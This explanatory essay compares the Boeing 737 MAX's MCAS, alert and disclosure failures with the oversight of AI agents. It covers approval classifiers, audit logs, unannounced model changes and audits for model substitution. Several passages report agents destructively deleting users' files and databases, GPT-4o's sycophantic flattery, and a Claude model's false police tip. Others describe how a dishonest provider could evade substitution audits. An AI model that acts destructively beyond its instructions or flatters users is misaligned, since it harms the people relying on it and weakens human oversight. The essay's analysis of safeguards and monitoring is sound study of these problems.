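Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and risked nothing of their own, so people may be more careful on their own computers. But even if people there caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. The test was more realistic than a typical test flight in one respect, because the testers did not know what was coming.

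Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse.

These results support moving routine checks from people to software, but the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then takes over in the sessions with the most trouble, perhaps after hours of doing something else.

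Psychologists call the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to watch it less closely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from driver assistance. Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, knew Autopilot's limits better than most drivers, but when he tested it in 2016, he wrote that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

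### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted more than 48,000 of his working files in 103 seconds. The account comes from one Reddit post, since removed, which TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported as an allegation. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) retells it in more detail. The developer had asked the agent to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. It completed ten such jobs without trouble, but the eleventh required it to clear out an old test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the pointers and deleted the live files.

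At an even pace, 48,000 files in 103 seconds is about 466 a second. The table shows how many files would have been gone before a person responded.

| Time to respond | Where the time comes from | Files already deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Boeing's assumption about pilots | About 1,860 |
| 10 seconds | The FAA's estimate after Lion Air | About 4,660 |
| 38 seconds | The crew of flight 302, from the first MCAS activation to the cutout switches | About 17,700 |
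| 45 seconds | The median Claude Code turn | About 21,000 |

The pace of deletion may have varied, and some of the 7,300 files that the agent was supposed to delete may have been deleted first. But the developer could not plausibly have reacted fast enough to save most of his work, and he had no reason to react. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent had written, so one command set off every deletion. The agent told him what had happened only afterwards, in a message that began by asking him to stop and read it, whereas a pilot facing MCAS could at least feel the column pulling.

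### When a loss can be undone

A defender of AI agents can fairly reply that a slow response matters less in software than in the air, because people can restore deleted files but not a crashed aircraft. In one of several recent cases that support this, a Cursor agent erased PocketOS's database with a single call that took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions.

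*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar recovery. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He restored them from Dropbox's version history. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Cowork agent deleted more than 15,000 of a venture capitalist's family photographs, bypassing the computer's Trash folder. Apple's support staff helped him restore them through iCloud, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

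In all three cases a company kept a copy that the agent could not reach, or at least had not destroyed. The developer who lost 48,000 files had used Git, the most common version-control software, but its stored copies and history were on the same computer and were deleted too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog's account of a user's report, describes a permanent loss of data in July 2026. Claude Code was clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, when a mistake with quotation marks turned its command into one that deleted everything it could reach. The deletion ran for four minutes. The agent noticed and tried twice to stop it, but its own safety classifier blocked both attempts as interference with running work. The project's director then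 shut the system down by hand. By that time the solid-state drive had erased the deleted data, as such drives routinely do to make room for new files, and recovery software found only file names. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

Even a full restoration does not undo all the harm. PocketOS's customers, which are rental businesses, had more than 30 hours of disruption. A backup also does not help when the harm is outside the user's files, as with a published password, a wrong payment or a false police tip.

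*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how, which would help users focus on actions that can't be undone. An agent's maker could also apply the logic of the hazard classes and judge each action by what happens if nobody responds in time. Deleting a file that has a recent copy elsewhere would need no prompt. Deleting the only copy, or sending private data to a stranger, would need a safeguard that works even if the user is slow or inattentive, such as delaying the deletion or not giving the agent the permission it would need.

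## Warning indicators and audit logs that users did not have

Boeing expected pilots to respond to an MCAS fault within seconds, but most 737 MAX cockpits lacked a working alert that would have pointed to the faulty sensor. The alert was standard equipment on every MAX, although popular accounts often describe it as an optional extra. A software error disabled it on about 80% of the planes, and Boeing knew about the error for more than a year before the first crash but did not tell airlines.

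### How the AOA DISAGREE alert stopped working

The AOA DISAGREE alert appears on the flight display when the two angle-of-attack (AoA) vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made it standard on the previous generation of 737s in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and kept it for the MAX. The AoA indicator, a dial that shows the measured angle, was optional, and only about a fifth of buyers paid for it.

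According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing gave contradictory instructions to the display software's supplier, now called Collins Aerospace. In January 2014 a joint review required the alert to work only on aircraft with the dial. Collins asked for clarification, and in November Boeing answered that the alert should not depend on the dial. In early 2015 Collins delivered software that followed this answer.

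That May, Boeing reported a different problem. The alert could appear alongside a flag meaning that a vane was sending no valid data, even though there was then nothing to compare. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert, so the alert could never appear on aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the change, confirmed that it solved the flag problem, and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

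Boeing found the error in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that the error did not affect safety, so Boeing put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020. The Boeing employee who represented the FAA in the matter agreed. In October another employee argued for a bulletin to let pilots "know what they may be missing". A colleague suggested a less urgent kind of notice, which Boeing drafted but never sent. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert.

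About 200 aircraft were flying without the AoA disagree alert when flight 610 crashed. Boeing told the FAA about the error only after the crash. Its bulletin to pilots on 6 November 2018 listed the alert among the signs of a false AoA reading, but only for aircraft with the optional dial. Boeing also moved up the software fix, which the FAA approved in February 2019. Boeing had delivered one aircraft with the fix when the FAA grounded the MAX in March.

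Boeing (2019) defended its decision in a public statement. It said that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and similar readings, and that the alert gave only supplemental information and had never been a safety feature. A Boeing safety board reached the same conclusion in December 2018, and an FAA board agreed two months later. The statement also said, correctly, that the software "delivered to Boeing" contained the error, but it left out that Boeing had tested and accepted the software.

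*A malfunctioning 737 Max warning light could cost Boeing millions* (Levin, 2020) reported that the FAA held that the alert had to work on every MAX once it was part of the approved design, whether or not safety required it. The FAA considered fines, but the House committee knew of none by September 2020. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* quotes the FAA as calling the issue "low risk" but also saying that earlier communication with airlines would have reduced confusion.

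Boeing's argument may justify delaying the repair, but not keeping quiet about the error. A pilot who believes the alert works will take its absence as a sign that the two vanes agree. The Indonesian investigators made this point about Lion Air's crews, who had no way of knowing that the message could not appear.

### What the alert could have done

On flight 610 the angle-of-attack vanes differed by about 21 degrees from the takeoff roll onwards, so a working AOA DISAGREE alert would probably have appeared well before MCAS first ran, two minutes into the flight. It would have suggested a single cause for the stick shaker and the conflicting speed and altitude readings. But Boeing had no emergency procedure for the alert, and the crew did not know that any software moved the stabilizer in response to the angle of attack, so the alert's wording would not have led them to the cutout switches.

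The Ethiopian crew could have made more use of the alert, because their manual by then linked a false AoA reading to repeated nose-down trim. If the alert had appeared before MCAS started, they might have expected the trim to run away. They found the cutout switches in 38 seconds without it, so it could have saved only part of that time, though the aircraft was gaining speed throughout.

The AOA DISAGREE alert would probably have been most useful on the evening before the Lion Air crash. The investigators concluded that it should have appeared on that evening's flight to Jakarta and might have helped mechanics find the fault. The captain reported speed and altitude warnings, which have several possible causes, whereas AOA DISAGREE would have pointed to the sensors. Two earlier checks had missed the 21-degree error, one at Xtra Aerospace, the Florida workshop that refurbished the sensor, and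 the other when the engineer installed it in Denpasar. The alert would have been an automatic third check.

### The MCAS light that Boeing did not build

Boeing also considered a light for MCAS itself, and a November 2012 design memo included a mock-up of one that would have lit up if MCAS failed to activate. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress in 2019 that Boeing had dropped the MCAS light because an existing light covered the same function. The existing light indicated failures of the speed trim system, the older software that MCAS extended.

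According to a Boeing email from May 2014, an MCAS failure would be rated a minor hazard if the cockpit announced it and a major one if it did not. The email also contained the question "what would the crew do?" and described the speed trim system as "not all that reliable", a drawback of having MCAS share a light with it.

The light would have stayed dark on both fatal flights, because it indicated only that MCAS had failed to activate, and on those flights MCAS activated when it shouldn't have. Pilots could still have learned about MCAS from the light, because Boeing would have had to explain the "MCAS" label in the manual, and pilots would have asked what the system did.

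### What a useful record of an agent's actions contains

Companies that sell AI agents mostly offer audit logs, which let an employer check later who did what and when. A useful log must show who gave the instruction, what the agent read and changed, whether each action succeeded, and whether a person approved it.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a record that can hold most of this. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and OpenTelemetry is a standard format for sending activity data to monitoring software. The record lists every tool the agent used, how long it took and whether it worked. It shows whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether existing permissions let it run automatically. A shared identifier connects all the actions that followed from a request. With such a record, Emily's company could tell whether she had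 clicked "approve" on the deletion of her messages or a default setting had allowed it.

By default, though, the record leaves out the content of prompts and the details of each action. It lists the folders the user connected, but not the files the agent read or changed, unless the company turns on a setting called content capture. An employer could therefore see that the agent had used a tool in a session but not which document it had changed.

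According to Microsoft, each record in the logs for its Copilot assistants lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used for an answer, and whether it read, created or modified them. The record can also include the model's name and version, and a mark on any item in which Microsoft's software detected hidden instructions. An investigator could therefore trace a bad answer to the email that caused it. The record identifies the user's messages by number but does not contain their text.

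### Who gets the record

Both companies make some of these records depend on the customer's plan or on an extra payment.

| Record | What it covers | Who can get it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit log export | Logins, new chats, uploaded files and changes to projects, for the past 180 days | Enterprise customers |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts of chats and of Cowork and Claude Code sessions, including tool use | Enterprise customers |
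| Anthropic's OpenTelemetry stream | Individual agent actions and approvals, as they happen | Team and Enterprise customers, after an administrator sets it up |
| Microsoft's Copilot audit records | Use of Microsoft's own AI products, including the files they accessed | Organizations with standard auditing, at no extra charge |
| Microsoft's records of other companies' AI | Use of those products, for 180 days | Organizations that turn on pay-as-you-go billing |

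People with individual Claude subscriptions get none of Anthropic's three records. They can reread a conversation, but that is a weaker record because it may be long and may not show every detail of what the agent did.

Even Enterprise customers can miss an agent's actions if they rely on Anthropic's audit log export, because none of the events Anthropic lists for it is an action by an agent. A security team that exported this log after an agent deleted files would find the user's login and perhaps an identifier for the chat, but not its title or content. For those, the team would need the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software fetch the data.

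The Compliance API also has a list of events, which Anthropic keeps for six years. According to Anthropic's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, the list starts only when the customer first enables it. A company that enables it after an incident cannot use it to recover earlier events.

### Activity that never reached the log

When Cowork came out in January 2026, none of Anthropic's central logs covered it. Syracuse University kept the agent switched off for this reason, according to *Claude Cowork*, its February notice to staff and students. The notice quotes Anthropic's advice to customers who need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". Unlike Boeing, Anthropic had disclosed the gap, so the university could protect itself.

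Anthropic later added Cowork and Claude Code sessions to the Compliance API. It wrote in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the change "closes a gap". *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, dates the general release of the Cowork coverage to 26 August 2026, seven months after the agent's launch. In February, Syracuse had described Claude Code as already covered by its audit systems. The university may have meant a different log, but the mismatch suggests that even a careful customer can struggle to work out which activity a vendor records.

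A case at Microsoft comes closer to the AOA DISAGREE alert, because customers had no reason to doubt that the log worked. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed by accident, while testing Pistachio's own software, that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file to answer a question without logging that it had opened it. He reported the flaw, and Microsoft rated it "important" and released a full fix in mid-August, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

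Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. It had also declined to list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, at first because the fix was automatic and customers did not need to act. But the fix could not restore the missing log entries, so an organization that had used Copilot before 18 August might still rely on an incomplete log in an investigation or a lawsuit. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the same problem a year earlier. Boeing had similarly left airlines to rely on an alert that it knew was not working on most of their aircraft.

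Microsoft's log has had other gaps. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some administrative changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. After the researchers reported four missing event types, two still did not appear consistently. A customer's own settings can also create gaps. SANS warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) that Copilot's records silently stop reaching a company's monitoring system if the subscription to one feed lapses.

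Someone reading the log can't easily detect any of these faults, because a log with a missing entry looks the same as a complete one. The practical remedy is to test the log by having an agent carry out a known set of actions and checking that each one appears. Boeing discovered the missing alert through this kind of routine testing.

### Why a complete log would not have been enough

A live warning reaches someone who can still change the outcome, while a log helps people find the cause afterwards. The AOA DISAGREE alert would have done both, since the crew could have reacted to it in flight and then written it down for the mechanics.

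The 737 MAX's flight data recorder stored both AoA readings, and on the evening flight to Jakarta it recorded all the evidence needed to identify the bad sensor. Nobody examined that evidence before the aircraft took off again the next morning. Even a perfect audit log from an AI company would likewise help customers only after the event, whereas the AOA DISAGREE alert was also meant to warn pilots during the flight.

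Reading logs can shorten a slow failure but does much less against a fast one. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and a daily review of submitted forms could have cut that to one day. Events appear in the Compliance API's list within a minute, but an agent deleting files at the pace of the 48,000-file case would have removed about 28,000 files in that time.

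Anthropic's OpenTelemetry stream narrows the difference between a log and a warning, because it sends events as they happen and a company can set its monitoring software to raise an alarm. The alarm goes to the company's security staff, though, and the person using the agent may see nothing. Microsoft's mark for hidden instructions similarly helps an administrator who checks the log, but unless the product also shows a notice, the employee about to act on the answer does not learn that its source was suspect.

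The closest equivalent to AOA DISAGREE would be a notice to the user that two sources conflict. If an agent identified its account as a test account but the software reported a live one, the notice would state both and show the pending action. The repaired MCAS also shuts itself off when its sensor readings disagree, and an agent's harness could similarly hold the action until the user responds.

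A warning helps only if the user understands it. A Lion Air pilot who saw an AOA DISAGREE alert would still not have known about MCAS, and a user who doesn't know that an agent can send email will learn little from a warning about its outgoing mail server. The warning has to describe the consequence, such as "this will send a message to 40 customers", rather than the internal fault.

### Whether companies should charge for logs

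In the summer of 2023, Microsoft disclosed that hackers, whom it linked to China, had read email at about 25 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a higher-priced plan whose logs recorded when someone accessed a message. Customers on cheaper plans had no such record. According to Pistachio, a US senator criticized Microsoft for the charge and called audit logging an essential security feature. About a week after the disclosure, Microsoft said it would add the detailed email logs to its standard plans at no extra cost and keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

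Microsoft's current approach to AI partly follows that reversal, since its standard auditing includes records of its own Copilots. Longer storage can still cost more. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, an administrator's blog post, says that Microsoft keeps records of changes to Copilot agents for up to 180 days, or 365 for customers with its expensive E5 licence.

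There are reasonable arguments for charging for audit logs. Full transcripts take up storage, and keeping them searchable for years requires staff and secure systems. Most individuals have no compliance department and would never open an audit file. Detailed logs also create risks. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompt text in a general audit log would violate employees' privacy, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest confidential information from the log.

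These arguments apply much more strongly to transcripts than to a plain list of actions. A list needs only the time, the tool, the file or recipient, the result and who approved it. If each entry takes a kilobyte, an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day needs only about 180 megabytes of storage for 180 days of entries. File names and recipients can be sensitive too, so an employer needs rules about who may read them. But the concern about spying on employees doesn't apply to an individual subscriber reading a list of what their own agent did.

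Individuals need such a list as much as companies do. The venture capitalist whose family photographs Cowork deleted, for example, needed to know which files were gone. Anthropic can fairly charge for several of the audit features it reserves for Enterprise customers, such as central access to everyone's sessions and six years of storage. Boeing likewise charged extra for the AoA dial, which was reasonable as long as the alert worked without it.

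## Changes to the system that were not announced or fully rechecked

Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Some of the documents behind the FAA's decision still described the original version.

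### How MCAS grew

The original MCAS had a narrow purpose. Without it, the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling rules in windup turns, a test maneuver in which pilots tighten a turn at high speed until the wing nears a stall. The software activated only when it detected both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, the extra load people on board feel in a tight turn. A faulty angle-of-attack vane alone could hardly have triggered this version in an ordinary climb, because the g-force would have been normal.

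Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. An aircraft can approach that kind of stall in straight flight, without a high g-force, so Boeing made a high angle-of-attack reading enough to trigger the extended MCAS. MCAS also had to move the tail further, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

The old limit of 0.6 degrees would have protected a pilot who reacted slowly. At the final version's speed of 0.27 degrees a second, the movement would have reached that limit in about two seconds, before the four seconds that Boeing allowed for a reaction. Reaching the new limit of 2.5 degrees takes nine seconds, so the damage depended on how soon the pilot intervened.

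Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

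MCAS kept its name as the system changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the aircraft's certification, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because the KC-46 tanker already had it. But the tanker's version could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and its pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

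### What Boeing rechecked, and whom it told

Boeing did repeat one assessment after the March 2016 change. Pilots reevaluated the hazards of MCAS in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the same ratings, according to the NTSB. Accounts differ on what the tests covered. The NTSB reports that they included unwanted movement up to the software's limit. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing tested neither the full 2.5 degrees at low speed nor repeated activations. Whichever account is right, the tests left out the other alerts.

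Boeing did not repeat its analysis of the software's failures when it extended the software to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. Revision C of the software's requirements covered only high speeds, and the panel found that the safety analysis stopped there. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft back to neutral after each.

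The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment also omitted the extension to low speeds. Asian Aviation's *Boeing design, pilots and maintenance faulted in Lion Air crash* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the new limit allowed much greater stabilizer movement than the original safety assessment specified.

DOT OIG (2020), a report by the US transportation department's inspector general, found that FAA test pilots knew about the change because they flew the aircraft with the stronger MCAS. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know about the change, and recommended letting Boeing itself approve the assessment. Boeing also kept its revised hazard assessment, which included the catastrophic ten-second case, from the FAA.

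Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of the final design "on numerous occasions". This is compatible with the inspector general's findings, because telling test pilots did not ensure that the news reached the engineers who judged the hazard or the official who decided what airline pilots needed to read. According to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), Boeing submitted no documents detailing the change, and FAA engineers first examined MCAS closely more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

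### How an AI product changes after release

AI companies change their products far more often than Boeing changed MCAS, and in more ways. They can train a model further and release the new weights (the numbers that make up the model) under the old name. They can rewrite the hidden instructions or change the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before answering. They can also change the harness, which can change what the model reads and remembers.

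*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds two changes that mainly save money. In quantization, a company stores a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes less accurate. In distillation, it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. (An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model.)

When an AI model changes, its published description often stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT, all under one name. The company publishes system cards for big launches, so the card from GPT-4o's release did not describe how the model behaved after the fifth update.

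### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Introduced | Change | Effect on users | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Less capable work | 7 April | 34 |
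| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April | 15 |
| 16 April | A hidden instruction to write less | Worse code | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort produced only slightly less capable work, with much shorter waits. Anthropic announced and explained the change in a message inside the program. It later added notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

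The reasoning bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after a break, Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

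Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the bug, which affected only sessions resumed after a long break. Anthropic's staff were often using a different build of the program from the public's, and two unrelated experiments hid the fault from them. The company took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards it gave the faulty code and related code to two of its models to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

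The hidden instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users described very different symptoms because the changes overlapped and affected different sessions. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that customers cancelled subscriptions, that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Anthropic published its explanation on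 23 April, 50 days after the first change.

Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public build, to test every change to the hidden instructions on each model, and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's case lasted days instead of weeks but affected far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

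OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new score probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

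The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. The user trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Boeing's simulator tests had a similar weakness because they left out the alarms.

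OpenAI had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details of what had changed. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from feedback and usage data that something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days.

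### How an outsider can detect a change

A user who suspects a change usually has only an impression to go on, and a language model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. A better method is to regularly run a fixed set of tasks with clear right answers, using the same settings each time, and compare the pass rates. The user has to start before the change to have a baseline.

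Suppose a service passes 180 of 200 tasks in March (90%) and 160 of 200 in April (80%), for a combined pass rate of 85%. If the service had not changed, the difference between the monthly rates would vary by chance with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.036. The observed difference of 0.10 is about 2.8 standard errors (*z* ≈ 2.8). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 200 comparisons.

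Detecting smaller changes requires many more tasks. The table assumes that the service used to pass 90% of tasks and that the user treats a *z* above 1.96 as evidence of change. That threshold gives a false alarm in about one comparison in 20 when the service has not changed.

| New pass rate | *z* if 200 tasks show exactly this drop | Tasks per run for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
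| 80% | 2.8 | About 200 |
| 85% | 1.5 | About 680 |
| 87% | 0.9 | About 1,770 |

If the 3% drop Anthropic measured was three percentage points, a customer comparing results on 200 tasks would probably have missed it. Anthropic's own tests did not detect it for weeks. Someone who runs the comparison every week should also expect two or three false alarms a year, and could require a higher *z* or repeat the test before complaining.

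The user can get stronger evidence from the same tasks by counting how many changed result. If 24 tasks went from pass to fail and only 4 went the other way, the total still falls from 180 to 160, but *z* rises to 20/√28, or about 3.8, because the tasks that gave the same result both times no longer add noise. Running each task several times also shows whether a failure was a fluke. But repeating 20 tasks ten times shows only whether results on those 20 have changed, and the service may have become worse at something else.

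The tests also have to run in the product that people use. Anthropic's changes affected Claude Code but not its API, so a programmer who tested the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

### Auditing which model is running

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests based on a model's choice of words instead of its pass rate. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picks from the likely ones. Some APIs return these probabilities, which can shift after a change too small to affect most answers.

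*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used log probabilities to check 189 API endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, run by seven of the ten providers. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed, and the method cannot show whether they made the models worse.

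Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and some may secretly run a cheaper one. An auditor can download the real model and compare its answers with the provider's. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the auditor can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could try to avoid detection by recognizing unusual test questions and sending only those to the real model, so an audit should use questions that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did this for 10% of requests, about 20 of 200 answers would come from the wrong model, and no single answer would reveal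 it.

Honest providers can also appear to have substituted a model, because their settings and hidden instructions differ. *API-TAIL* separates the two cases using the fact that a setting shifts all of a provider's answers together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that look unusual under any setting. The study collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints that served two open-weight models. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which tools a model chooses in set situations instead of the text it writes, and it detected a substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. It also cites an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for the Llama model, though a flag from a text-based test may reflect different instructions rather than a different model.

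A test built to avoid false accusations can miss changes that matter to users. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test designed to ignore honest changes to a model's settings. It estimated the share of traffic from another model at 0.53 after a real substitution but only 0.04 after a small change in temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The test is also designed to ignore changes in effort, so it could confirm that a service was running the right model and still miss a change like the one Claude Code's users complained about.

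### Pinned versions and frequent updates

Developers who use a model through an API can often pin a dated version, which lets them keep using it until the company retires it and test a new version before they switch. Users of consumer apps usually can't do this. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a simple list of changes and a way to defer or decline an update.

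Pinning a model would not have prevented the Claude Code problems, because the weights never changed. Users would also have had to pin the program around the model, and anyone who pinned a version with the reasoning bug would have kept the bug after version 2.1.101 fixed it.

Frequent updates also let companies repair faults quickly. OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the hidden instructions three days after the rollout began, without needing anyone's permission. The FAA approved the repaired MCAS two years after the Lion Air crash, and for the first four months the aircraft kept flying with the original software. If researchers find a way for outsiders to steal data through an assistant, as they did with EchoLeak, every customer needs the fix at once, and an old version that a company keeps available may stay vulnerable. Companies also have to set aside computing capacity for each old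 version they keep available.

Release notes cost much less than pinning and do not delay repairs. They can't list bugs the company doesn't know about, but dated notes let users check what changed on the day a problem began. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Announcements may not be enough, though. When Claude Code's default effort setting changed, most users kept the new default despite the notices.

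Companies could therefore reserve stronger protections for changes that give a product more authority or make its work less careful, such as letting an agent delete files without asking when it used to ask. For these changes, a company could repeat its safety tests, tell users in advance, and leave existing users on the old setting until they choose the new one. Under a rule like this, Boeing would have had to redo its failure analysis when it more than quadrupled the limit on MCAS. Companies could still release urgent security fixes immediately and explain them once the explanation would no longer help attackers.

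## Behaviour that was concealed and behaviour the developer did not know about

A company can announce a change only if it knows what the change does. OpenAI did not warn users that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would flatter them, because its release tests had not measured flattery. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, although its engineers had designed it. Such cases can be distinguished by whether the developer knew about the behaviour and whether it told users.

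| | Developer told the users | Developer did not tell the users |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer knew** | Claude Fable 5 hands cybersecurity questions to a weaker model and shows a notice | Boeing kept MCAS out of pilots' manuals |
| **Developer did not know** | A general warning that a model can make mistakes | A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip |

The answers can change over time. Anthropic did not know about the murder tip for 72 days, then knew for nine days before telling the police. The answers can also differ within one company, as they did at Boeing.

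### What Boeing told the FAA

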